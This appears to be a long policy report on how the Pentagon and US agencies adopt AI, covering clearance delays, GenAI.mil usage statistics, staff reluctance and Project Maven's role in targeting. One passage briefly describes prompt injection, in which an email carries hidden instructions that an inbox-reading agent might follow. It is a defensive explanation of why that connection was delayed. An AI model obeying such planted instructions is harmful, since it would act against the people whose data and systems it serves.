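After officials approve a model for a classified network, people have to install it, connect it to an agency's data and repair it. On a Top Secret network, each of these people needs a clearance. A company employee without one waits about eight months on average to get it, 40 days longer than Pentagon staff waited for ChatGPT Mil.

### How a person gets a clearance

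An engineer cannot apply for a clearance on her own. She needs a sponsor and a job that requires access to secrets. If her employer works for the Pentagon, the process has three stages:

1. In the initiation stage, she gives fingerprints and fills in a long questionnaire about her homes, jobs, finances and foreign contacts.
2. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most government background investigations, checks what she wrote. For Top Secret, investigators also interview her and people who know her.
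3. In the adjudication stage, an official weighs the findings and decides whether she is eligible.

Someone with a clearance can see only the secrets her work requires. Much Top Secret intelligence also belongs to a stricter category, sensitive compartmented information (SCI), and access to it requires a separate nomination and briefing.

DCSA presented its latest averages for company employees in September 2026, and ClearanceJobs reported them.

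| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

Other official figures are much lower. The *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, gave 57 days for Top Secret cases and 44 for Secret ones in early 2026. Those numbers cover only the investigation and leave out the slowest tenth of cases. GAO also audited figures from 2024 and found that some were inaccurate or incomplete, and that nobody had measured some of the time spent in the initiation stage. An engineer's real wait may therefore be longer than 243 days.

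The official's decision now takes longer than the investigation. According to the March minutes of NISPPAC (2026), a committee of officials and contractors that advises on industrial security, DCSA had completed so many investigations that its adjudicators had a backlog of about 12,000 cases. The investigators' caseload has since grown again, from 98,000 in January to over 152,000 in the spring quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*.

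Nearly all of these people are likely to be cleared after waiting eight months. A Pentagon official told NISPPAC that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favorably. The checks may still help by discouraging people with something to hide from applying.

Politics can also stop the clearance process. Contractors' cases stalled during the government shutdown in the fall of 2025, and on November 3 DCSA restarted only those for work exempt from the shutdown, according to its *Some industry personnel and security clearances to resume* (2025).

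### Clearing the company and the room

The engineer's employer needs its own approval, called a facility clearance, which applies to the company rather than a building. Until the company is eligible, it cannot submit employees for clearances. MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026) found that agencies are often unwilling to sponsor companies or don't understand how to. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, collected its evidence from contractors, universities and industry groups, which have an interest in lighter rules.

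Foreign money lengthens this step. DCSA examines whether foreign owners, lenders or partners could influence the company, and may require safeguards such as independent directors. According to MITRE, this review commonly takes 40 weeks or more. A frontier lab with investors and customers around the world has a lot to disclose. Jane Dinkel, an industry representative at NISPPAC, complained that the form's question about agreements with foreign persons takes months of internal work to answer and brings in irrelevant commercial deals.

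The company then needs rooms with approved locks, alarms and access controls, where secret papers and computers must stay. A room for SCI may also need shielding to stop anyone outside from picking up stray signals from the equipment. Industry representatives told NISPPAC that accreditation takes 12 to 18 months, and blamed a backlog at a single accrediting organization. A lab can prepare the room while its engineers wait for their clearances, but the room will probably be ready last.

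### Why the lab's engineers can't see the fault

Suppose the analyst with the ship table finds that her new model keeps merging two ships with similar names. At an ordinary company, she would send the lab her question and the bad answer. Here she can't, because both are secret, and so are the logs. The lab's specialist in this kind of error may have no clearance, or may have one but lack permission to see her program's reports.

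A cleared engineer has to visit the secure room and try to reproduce the fault with invented ship names. If he succeeds, he can take the example back to his colleagues, who correct the model and send a new version through the security checks. If the fault appears only with the real reports, he has to describe it without revealing them, and his colleagues have to fix it without having seen it.

Only US citizens can get a clearance, which excludes many of the people who might help. In rare cases, a foreigner with unusual expertise can get a limited authorization, but not for Top Secret. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38% of top AI researchers at US institutions had taken their first degrees in China and 37% in the United States. These figures don't measure citizenship, and some of these researchers have since become Americans and can apply for a clearance. Still, a lab that picks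 only citizens for a project has to leave out a large part of its best staff.

Nationality can also matter outside classified work. The June 12 directive barred Anthropic's foreign employees from Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### When could ten engineers start?

Suppose a lab assigns ten engineers to a Top Secret project on December 7, 2026. The lab already has a facility clearance and a secure room. One engineer has a Top Secret clearance from another Pentagon project, seven are citizens without clearances, and two are foreigners. The lab replaces the foreigners with two more uncleared citizens, so nine people must apply for clearances.

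The cleared engineer can start almost at once. The Performance Accountability Council reports that moving a vetted person within the Pentagon takes up to two days. At the current average wait, a typical applicant would start around August 7, 2027.

The last one will probably take longer, and two official averages give a rough idea of how long. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gives 227 days for the fastest 90% of industry's Top Secret cases in late 2025. The newer average for all cases is 243 days. If conditions stayed the same between the two measurements, then:

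average for the slowest tenth = (243 − 0.9 × 227) ÷ 0.1 = 387 days

With nine applicants, the chance that at least one is in the slowest tenth is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. A sensible plan would therefore allow until late December 2027 for the last engineer, almost 13 months after the assignment. At the doubling times used earlier, the newest models would by then complete tasks 3.5 to 9 times as long as those the December 2026 models could complete.

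A lab with less in place would wait longer. The second row of the table assumes that the lab starts work on its room immediately. The third assumes that a 40-week foreign-ownership review must finish before anyone can apply, and that staff then work in a government room.

| The lab's position | First engineer | Typical applicant | Last engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a facility clearance and a room | 2 days | 8 months | 13 months |
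| Has a facility clearance but no room | 12 to 18 months | 12 to 18 months | 13 to 18 months |
| Has neither, and has foreign investors | 9 months | 17 months | 22 months |

These estimates exclude the extra steps for SCI and assume that all nine applicants pass. At a 98% pass rate, the chance that at least one fails is about one in six.

### Ways around the wait

The quickest workaround is to hire a company whose people already have clearances. Palantir did this work for Claude, and its engineers knew the Pentagon's networks. But an integrator can't retrain a lab's model, so difficult faults still go back to the lab. The lab also learns secondhand how its model is used, as when an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in the Maduro operation.

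Interim clearances let people start before the full investigation ends. Officials look at the questionnaire, fingerprints and a few quick checks, and accept some risk on the rest. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of the workers the government vets can begin on such a preliminary decision. That estimate includes many jobs with no access to secrets, and only about half of agencies supplied data for it. The council wants most preliminary decisions for high-risk jobs to take no more than 45 days by the end of fiscal 2028. At that speed, the typical applicant in the example would start in January instead of August. But an interim clearance usually does not give access to SCI, and someone who later fails the full check may already have been reading secrets for months.

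A lab can also place its own cleared staff inside an agency, as OpenAI does under its Pentagon contract. They know the model and can see the fault. But there are few of them, they can't discuss what they see with most of their colleagues, and the work takes them away from the lab's other projects. Moving them between projects can also be slow. LaToya Coleman, a security executive at the contractor ManTech, said that unresolved alerts from the government's continuous background checks had kept some cleared employees out of new programs, according to ExecutiveGov.

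In June 2025, the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former research chief at OpenAI. Each was to serve about 120 hours a year, or three working weeks. That is enough time to advise generals on what to buy and whom to hire, but not to maintain a model.

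The executives' employers also sell to the military. OpenAI received its first Pentagon award three days after Weil's commissioning. The CDAO, not the Army, made that award, and the talks had presumably started much earlier, so the timing is no evidence of favoritism. The Army said it would keep the officers away from decisions that could benefit their companies. If it does so strictly, the officers can't advise on the products they know best.

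Shared secure rooms may help more than any of these, because getting a room is often the slowest step. In the defense policy act for fiscal 2025, Congress set up a pilot program that lets small companies and universities rent approved space and systems from a provider. Jeff Spinnanger, a Pentagon security official who supports the idea, told NISPPAC he expected such services to resolve up to 70% of the issues MITRE had raised. He had firmer evidence for a pilot in the Department of the Air Force, which cut processing times for SCI access by 60% to 80%. A cut that large suggests much of the wait was paperwork.

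Labs also need cleared staff to protect themselves. If the government learns that foreign spies are after a lab's model weights, it may be unable to give the lab the details unless someone there has a clearance. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts how to make AI more secure. *AI Security Priorities*, the resulting agenda, includes vetting designed for sensitive AI work and sharing classified warnings with labs. Several employees of Irregular, which sells security services to labs, co-wrote it.

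### The government's own experts

Outside engineers can repair a model, but an agency needs its own staff to judge whether the repair worked and whether the next contract is worth signing. It competes with the labs for these people. Most federal salaries are capped just below $200,000, while experienced engineers at frontier labs can earn several times that, including stock.

Agencies can already hire faster and pay more for some jobs. Direct-hire authority lets them skip parts of the usual competition, and the government approved it for many AI jobs in 2023. Some defense and intelligence posts have special pay scales. In NSPM-11, the White House told agencies to use these powers but created no new ones.

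The most visible recruitment effort is Tech Force, which brings engineers into government for two years. It had placed about 500 of them in agencies by mid-November 2026 (Robles, 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*). The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs the program, had aimed for about 1,000 in the first group. Not all of the 500 work on AI, and an engineer who needs a new Top Secret clearance could spend a third of her two years waiting for it.

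More than 300,000 people left the federal civilian workforce in 2025, far more than agencies hired. That March, the General Services Administration closed 18F, its in-house team of software specialists. The overall total does not show how many AI experts left, so it is weak evidence of whether the government now has more or fewer of them.

It is hard to find out who holds the top jobs at the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO. In September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by late November the office's website listed only two leaders, Cameron Stanley and his deputy, Andy Mapes. Earlier versions of the site had named more.

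An anonymous source told Vincent that Army Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer directed the Maven Smart System, and suggested that several other senior posts were vacant. DefenseScoop had reported the appointment of a new Maven director only in August. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was running the program. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who now heads an AI startup, said it matters who runs a program like Maven.

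The Pentagon may well have a Maven director it has chosen not to name, and one anonymous source is weak evidence of widespread vacancies. But secrecy still causes problems, because a commander whose targeting software fails, or a lab that wants to connect a new model, needs to know who can make a decision. Stanley said that existing programs would continue without interruption.

### The reserve and the curriculum

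NSPM-11 set two more tasks due by October 3. The Pentagon and the director of national intelligence were to develop and implement an AI curriculum for national security staff, covering how to use AI within the rules and what the newest systems can and cannot do. OPM was to "initiate efforts to establish" a National Security Strategic Reserve of AI experts from outside government, who would help when agencies needed them.

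By early December, officials did not appear to have announced the launch of either the curriculum or the reserve. The curriculum could exist on internal networks, or consist mostly of older courses, since the memorandum tells the agencies to coordinate it with existing training. OPM could meet its deadline just by starting to plan. In September, Trump also floated an "AI Force" and compared it to the Space Force, but gave few details about its mission or authority (Graham, 2026, *Trump wants an 'AI Force.' What would that actually look like?*). He may have meant something quite different from the reserve.

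The memorandum does not say whether members of the reserve would get clearances in advance. If they applied only when an agency called them, a typical member without a clearance would not be ready for Top Secret work until eight months after the emergency began. Clearing several hundred experts ahead of time would avoid that delay, but it would add to DCSA's backlog, and the government would have to keep vetting people it might never call.

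## Do staff use the models once they have them?

More than half of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel have tried GenAI.mil, and about one in six use it almost every day. The portal handles only unclassified work, so none of them had to wait for a new clearance. The Pentagon has published counts of users and agents but little about results, so it is much harder to tell whether staff get more done.

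### Money and organizational change

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz argued that two factors predict which militaries adopt a new way of fighting. The first is how much it costs, which is less if the technology also has civilian buyers. The second is how much a military must change its recruiting, training and habits to use the innovation well.

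Horowitz argued in his adoption-capacity theory that an organization changes more easily if it defines its main task broadly, spends a lot on experiments and is young. Old organizations have built up rules, and many of their senior people owe their careers to the old methods.

The first three rows of the table are cases from the book. The last two apply the theory to language models.

| Innovation | Money | Organizational change | Who adopts it |
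|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | High | High | Very few navies |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Lower | States that can pay and want them |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Newer armed groups, but not older ones such as the Provisional IRA |
| A chatbot for office work | Low | Low | Almost any government, quickly |
| AI agents that run a planning process | Low at first, higher with heavy use | High | Few governments, slowly |

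A government can start cheaply because the labs have already paid to develop the models, which they also sell to millions of other customers. Heavy use costs more because each answer takes computing power. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said at a September conference that "we don't have the capacity" for AI in everything (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). He wants offices to choose models no larger than their tasks require.

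How much an office has to change depends on how it uses the model. A clerk can ask a chatbot to tidy a memo without changing how her office works. But if an agent drafts a plan that six offices used to write in turn, a commander has to decide which of the six still review it, who corrects it and what the others do instead. Hegseth called for this second kind of change in his strategy. He told the Department of War to work out how it would have designed its procedures if today's AI had existed at the time, and to rebuild them that way.

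By Horowitz's criteria, the Pentagon would be expected to get staff using chatbots quickly but to reorganize slowly. It spends heavily on experiments, but its services are old and have firm ideas about their jobs. The theory may fit AI less well than it fits aircraft carriers, which stayed much the same for years. If an office takes two years to reorganize around one model's abilities, it will have a very different model by the time it finishes.

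Kane and Chaudhry (2026) warn in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that without better policy, training and infrastructure, AI will stay in the few offices that adopt it early.

### What the user counts measure

GenAI.mil launched on December 9, 2025, with a pop-up on staff computers. The Department of War reported that some people suspected the pop-up was a cybersecurity test until posters and an email from Hegseth convinced them it was real. Fortune (2026) cited earlier reporting that the launch was rushed and that some staff had not heard of GenAI.mil.

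Use then grew quickly. The portal had 1.1 million unique users by early February and more than 1.2 million by late April, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave a figure of 1.5 million in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), published on June 12. In *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, Kelley (2026) reported a total of almost 1.7 million by early July.

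On September 22, Michael's deputy, James Mazol, again said that 1.7 million people had used the portal at least once. He estimated that half a million of them were "power users" who seemed to use generative AI almost every day. That same week, the Pentagon's top AI officer said that more than 2 million people had used the portal in a single week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026).

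The two September figures cannot both be right if they count the same people, because a week's users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever logged in. Mazol may have repeated the July total and missed the people who started using the portal after it added ChatGPT and Grok on August 31. The weekly figure may also count people twice if they open two of the chatbots.

| Measure | Latest figure | What it can include |
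|---|---|---|
| People who have ever used it | 1.7 million | Someone who typed one question in December and never returned |
| People who used it in one week | Over 2 million | Someone who logged in once to look at ChatGPT |
| Power users | About 500,000 | Someone who asks it to fix a sentence every morning |
| Prompts | Tens of millions by June | Questions that people repeated because the first answer was wrong |
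| Agents | Hundreds of thousands by June | Agents that nobody runs |

The last two figures come from a June announcement by the CDAO (2026), which also gave a total of 1.6 million users. If "tens of millions" means between 20 and 100 million prompts, the average user had sent between 12 and 62 in 28 weeks, or between about one every two weeks and two a week. Half a million people sending one prompt each working day would have sent about 65 million in that time. So by June, either a small group was sending most of the prompts, or daily use was still much rarer than in Mazol's September estimate.

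The starting number of users is also uncertain. Mazol said that roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when Trump's second term began. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) gives 80,000 as the number at the portal's launch, almost 11 months later. It also describes the 1.5 million as daily users, which is unlikely given Mazol's later estimate of half a million near-daily users. NIPRGPT, which the Air Force began phasing out in favor of GenAI.mil, had 700,000 users, so many of the portal's "new" users had probably used a chatbot at work before.

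Officials also have reasons to raise the usage counts. Under Hegseth's strategy, measures of usage and mission impact will largely decide which AI tools get funded. Usage is far easier to measure, so an office that wants to keep its funding may encourage people to log in. One official told Vincent that staff must run work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The rule is meant to make them learn, and it may, but it raises usage whether or not the work improves.

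The public evidence about results is mostly anecdotal. In its announcement, the CDAO says staff cut many tasks from months to days, but it does not list the tasks or explain how the time savings were measured. Jacob Glassman, a Pentagon science official, said he told a short-staffed team to use GenAI.mil for a report it had to write for Congress. About a week later, the team returned with what it called its best report in five years (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*).

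Reports to Congress are a sensible place to look for savings, since the Pentagon sent about 1,400 in 2020, up from 500 in 2000. But the team evaluated its own work. In a fairer test, half the teams would get the tool, all of them would be timed, and readers who don't know which teams used it would check the reports for mistakes.

### What the portal still lacks

One anonymous official estimated that four hours of government work takes 20 minutes at home, a 12-fold difference, but did not name the tasks. The official also said three features were missing at work: agents, access from other software and a connection to email. Anyone can check whether these have since been added.

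But agents had reached the portal months earlier. Google announced Agent Designer, a tool for building them, in March 2026, and the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* describes it as available to all 3 million personnel and requiring no coding experience. In July, a Pentagon team was teaching sailors at Pearl Harbor to build agents. The official may not have known about the tool, which would suggest a training problem. Or the official may have meant agents that write code and work across many programs, as commercial ones do, in which case the problem is with the portal.

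By early December, the Pentagon did not appear to have announced either of the other two features. Software access works through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. If a logistics officer has 200 maintenance reports to turn into a table, a short program can use an API to send them all to the model and collect the answers while she does something else. Without an API, she has to paste them in by hand, which takes almost seven hours at two minutes each.

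A better reason to delay the email connection is that an attacker could send a message with hidden instructions, and an agent that reads the inbox might follow them. The Pentagon would want to test for this before allowing the connection on a network full of sensitive data. The API carries risks too, but a program that only sends maintenance reports and receives text can do much less damage.

Even a 12-fold speedup may change a working week only a little. If an employee has one such four-hour task each week, she saves 3 hours and 40 minutes, or about 9% of a 40-hour week. If all half a million power users saved that much, the Pentagon would save about 1.5% of its staff's working time. Larger gains would require speeding up many more tasks or dropping some of them.

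The Pentagon's GenAI.mil Task Force, led by an Army captain and an Air Force captain, places technical experts inside military units to help people find those tasks. The task force worked with the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps at Fort Bragg in North Carolina. According to Collins, a Pentagon office said in a LinkedIn post that the team was reducing work there from days to minutes.

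This approach should work better than a pop-up, because an expert who watches a unit for a week can see which jobs its staff repeat. But it is slow. If one expert needed a month to help an office of 50 people, reaching all 3 million staff would take 60,000 months of work, or five years for a team of 1,000. The task force can reach most staff only if the units it helps teach others.

### Why people hold back

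Suppose the logistics officer asks a model how many spare engines her base needs, and its answer is far too low. She signs the order, and aircraft are grounded for a month. Hegseth's public strategy has no rule about who is responsible for such a mistake, so she would be wise to assume that she is. If the model is right, she saves an hour and nobody notices. An employee who thinks this way may avoid the tool even if she believes it is usually right.

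Staff with questions about using the models may also have nobody to ask. The Pentagon office in charge of responsible AI use had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026 (Oliverio 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

Local rules add to the doubt. When the Army blocked NIPRGPT, people at an Army post could no longer ask it questions that were still allowed at an air base. Such conflicts should be rarer now that all the Pentagon's services have chosen GenAI.mil. Written rules can also encourage use, because employees no longer have to guess what they may do. The Pentagon's procedures for writing software with AI took effect on September 8, nine months after GenAI.mil opened, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026).

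Middle managers have their own reasons to hesitate. A manager has to vouch for work that a model partly wrote, and if her team finishes early, she may lose people or budget instead of getting credit. But as the official with the AI rule shows, she can also be the strongest force for change, because staff care more about what their own boss expects than about an office poster.

Poor data also discourages staff from using the models. Without access to the base's maintenance records, a model's answer about how many engines the officer needs is only a guess, and after two bad guesses she will stop asking. The CDAO partly addressed this problem in June by moving GAMECHANGER, a search tool covering more than 50,000 defense policy documents, onto the portal. That helps with policy questions, but somebody still has to clean and connect each unit's own spreadsheets.

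Some staff may fear for their jobs. Glassman said that the Pentagon used AI agents to cover extra work after a resignation program left it short-staffed. A worker could reasonably conclude that the Pentagon will not replace the next person to leave, which would give her good reason to hide how much time the tool saves her.

There is little public evidence on how common each of these motives is at the Pentagon. It matters which are most common, because clearer rules would reassure an officer who fears blame but not a manager who fears losing her budget.

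### How much should people trust the answers?

Some reluctance to use the models prevents mistakes. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to management consultants. On tasks that suited the model, the consultants worked about 25% faster and produced better results. On a task chosen because the model tended to get it wrong, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it. Current models are far better than GPT-4, but people still have to judge which tasks a model can't do well.

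How much people know about AI affects how far they rely on its advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, but this levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, not soldiers, but the result suggests that an hour of basic training could turn a sceptical employee into an overconfident one.

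Too little trust is also a problem. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, some of them wrong, became less willing to rely on it than on a human forecaster, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

That finding supports one of Kane and Chaudhry's arguments against rushing. They write that if the Pentagon cuts testing short to install a model within 30 days, soldiers will discover its weak points in the field, stop trusting it and work around it. Their evidence that models are unreliable is weaker. They cite a 2025 test in which leading models made up answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions, but that result is a poor guide to newer models that look things up in a library.

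Staff can guard against a model's errors without giving up all the time it saves. Suppose an analyst has 100 reports to summarize, and each takes her 30 minutes, or 50 hours in all. A model can draft all the summaries in a few minutes, but five of them contain a serious error. Comparing each draft with its report takes her 10 minutes, so she can check them all in about 17 hours.

- If her boss bans the tool, she spends 33 hours more than she needs to.
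- If her boss lets her use it but requires the check, she finishes in 17 hours and can catch the five errors.
- If her boss forbids the check to save time, she gains another 17 hours and passes on five serious errors.

The right choice depends on what the summaries are for. If they only help colleagues decide which reports to read in full, five errors may be acceptable, and she could check one summary in ten. If a commander will use them to choose targets, the 17 hours are well spent.

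### The Barrier Removal Board

Hegseth gave his Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, the power to overrule resistance by waiving rules that the law doesn't require. He put Michael's office in charge of the board. According to Air University, he said in January that slow approvals and refusals to share data are now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

The board can help when a cautious official is slow to approve a tool, because it takes the decision away from that official. Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers were long overdue for removal. But the board can only remove rules, so it cannot clean a unit's data, teach an officer when to doubt an answer or settle who takes the blame for a wrong one. It could also waive a rule like the analyst's 17-hour check, which looks like delay to anyone who doesn't know how many errors it catches. The Pentagon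 does not appear to have published a list of what the board has waived, so outsiders can't tell whether it usually removes needless barriers or useful checks.

Kane and Chaudhry object that the Pentagon has added models faster than it has added people to test them. It did not increase its number of evaluators or lawyers to match the eight agreements of May. They add that Trump did not assign an office or direct any money to the assurance work in his June memorandum.

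### The July demonstrations

Hegseth also ordered seven "pace-setting projects" to prove the new approach worked. Each was to have one leader, report progress every month and deliver a first demonstration to real users within six months, by July 9, 2026. A blank cell in the table means there is no confirmed public result.

| Project | Aim | Public progress |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Test new ways of fighting with and against AI | 25 companies chosen for an event by early June |
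| Agent Network | Use AI agents in battle management | Launched in late June |
| Ender's Foundry | Improve military simulations | |
| Open Arsenal | Turn intelligence into weapons in hours, not years | |
| Project Grant | Make deterrence more dynamic | |
| GenAI.mil | Give all staff leading models, at every level of secrecy | Open for unclassified work since December 2025 |
| Enterprise Agents | Write a playbook for agents in office work | |

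The Swarm Forge entry comes from Jamison's *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (2026), and the Agent Network entry comes from ExecutiveGov. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed its deadline for the demonstrations and had not commented on the projects' status.

The criticism is too harsh on GenAI.mil, which had almost 1.7 million users by the deadline, although in September Mazol still described its expansion to Secret and Top Secret networks as a plan. The criticism of the other six projects is harder to dismiss, because choosing companies and launching a project are not results. But some demonstrations may have taken place in private, since Hegseth required the project leaders to show their progress to two senior officials, not to the public, and several projects deal with war plans.

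The Pentagon does not appear to have answered the charge or published later results. In November, experts urged its renamed AI office to tell the public as much as the CDAO used to, Vincent reported. The office should have figures to publish, because Hegseth ordered monthly data on how fast each project puts new tools into use. An unclassified summary of that data would show whether the projects are late, and would be a better measure of the Pentagon's progress than another count of logins.

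## How quickly have military and intelligence operations changed?

The Pentagon spent almost nine years developing the AI system that its commanders used against Iran in February 2026. The language model inside that system had been there for only about 15 months. The NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos within about two weeks of its announcement.

### Project Maven from 2017 to 2026

American drones in Iraq and Afghanistan filmed so much video that analysts never watched some of it, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, wanted AI to search the video first. For $120,000, a startup trained a model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. The demonstration impressed Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, who approved Project Maven in April 2017. Kraus (2026) recounts this history in *How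 the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

The Pentagon fielded Maven in eight months, but getting useful results from it took longer. Work wanted the software in the field by the end of the year, and the team met his deadline in Somalia. The special operators there found it useless and disconnected it. They later got some value from it. During one raid, for example, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. But more than half of the software's detections were still wrong.

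Google, one of Maven's contractors, left after its employees protested in 2018, but its algorithms kept supporting operations in Afghanistan because its contract ran until 2019. Another company then maintained them until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. The Pentagon had lost two suppliers of the same software years before it broke with Anthropic. Maven could continue because it used several companies, and Microsoft and Amazon were willing to replace Google.

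At first, soldiers saw Maven's detections in the programs they already used to watch drone video. In 2018, Cukor began working with Palantir and other organizations on a separate platform, and Palantir's version became the Maven Smart System. It shows drone video, satellite images, radar and intelligence reports on one map. By 2024, US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, was using the system to draw on 179 data sources. Connecting them was hard because many sensors use formats that other systems can't easily read.

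| Date | Event | Time since Maven began |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Work approves Project Maven | – |
| By December 2017 | The team fields algorithms in Somalia | 8 months |
| 2018 | Google decides to leave, and work on Palantir's platform begins | About 1 year |
| 2020 | The Army's 18th Airborne Corps starts testing the platform for targeting | About 3 years |
| May 2022 | The corps regularly sends Ukraine possible targets | 5 years |
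| November 2024 | Palantir announces that it will bring Claude to classified networks | 7.5 years |
| February 2026 | The Iran war begins | Almost 9 years |
| March 2026 | The Pentagon orders that Maven become a program of record | Almost 9 years |

Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, issued that last order on March 9, 2026, nine days after the war began. He also gave the CDAO 30 days to assume oversight of the system. By then, every combatant command, the headquarters that run US military operations, already used Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The Pentagon had put the system into wide use before arranging permanent funding, the reverse of its standard buying process. Its budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle management platform.

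### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The 18th Airborne Corps deploys quickly to crises. From 2020, it tested Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers practiced the steps of an attack:

1. They searched images and sensor data for possible targets.
2. They identified and located each target and ruled out any that they could not lawfully attack.
3. They ranked the rest and assigned them to units with suitable weapons.
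4. The units fired, first in simulations and later with live rounds at practice targets.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the Iraq war. Many consider that cell the most efficient in US military history.

The 99% reduction can't all be due to AI, because computers, satellites and communications also improved over the roughly two decades the comparison spans. The 20 people were also working in exercises, with company engineers beside them. Probasco left out operational details because the military still uses the system, so outsiders can't check how the Army measured performance. The reduction is probably large, but the exact ratio may not hold in a war.

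The exercises also improved the software. Developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to them, and engineers sat with soldiers to learn which features were helpful or frustrating. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm was doing worse in changing weather, they worked with the developers to improve it. Michael Kurilla, the general who led the corps, judged progress by how efficiently it found targets, not by whether the software had reached planned milestones. Kurilla, an early champion of Maven, later led Central Command, the headquarters that would use it against Iran.

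Few military offices have these advantages. Cukor and his Army counterpart, Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, understood AI, military operations and contracting. The contractor ECS Federal adapted a secure network it had already built, which let new companies join quickly. Some companies worked at a loss or before signing a contract. An office that buys the same software without these people and arrangements will probably see slower results.

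The corps first used Maven in a real war in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. By May, after fixing some early technical problems, the corps was regularly sending Ukraine the locations of what it called "points of interest". On some days it sent 70, and on its busiest day 267, according to Kraus. The soldiers took only about three months to adapt Maven to the war, but they had already practiced with it for two years.

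### What language models added

Maven's early AI mainly recognized objects in images. The language models that arrived after November 2024 let an analyst ask questions in ordinary words. The models can search thousands of detections for patterns over time, summarize reports and suggest possible courses of action. A language model also helps staff search Maven's library of rules on sharing intelligence with allies.

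An anonymous official told Manson that language models made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. If the two gains multiply, targeting is 50 times as fast. The official worked for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces some of Maven's AI. CSIS gives no method for either number.

Software that does part of a process 50 times as fast won't speed up the whole process by that much. In a hypothetical case, processing a target takes 10 hours, of which 9 go to searching and paperwork and 1 to a commander's judgment. Cutting the 9 hours by a factor of 50 leaves about 11 minutes, so the total falls to about 1 hour and 11 minutes, which is 8.5 times as fast. The commander's judgment then takes up 85% of the total, up from 10%, so anyone who wants to go faster still will be tempted to shorten it.

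### The first weeks of the Iran war

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the war, and 13,000 in the first 38 days. That is about one target every 86 seconds on the first day, and an average of about 340 a day over the 38 days. Each decision could take longer than 86 seconds because many people worked at once and some sites had been on American lists for years.

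The Pentagon declined to give examples of what Maven did in Iran. Public demonstrations and officials' descriptions suggest the following division of work.

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Gather | Puts images, signals and reports on one map | Connect the sources and keep databases current |
| Find | Marks possible targets in images | Check the labels |
| Plan | Summarizes reports, ranks targets and suggests courses of action | Decide which targets to pursue |
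| Match | Ranks available weapons by distance, fuel and time | Choose one |
| Strike | Passes on the order and shows images of the result | Give the order and judge the damage |

Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as one piece of a much larger system, and Maven's image recognition dates from 2017, long before Claude. It is therefore misleading to say that Claude chose the targets.

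A person may approve each step without thinking carefully about it. One officer described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says people always analyze the situation, including its context and the legal intent. Both accounts could be accurate, since practice may vary between offices or with how busy an office is.

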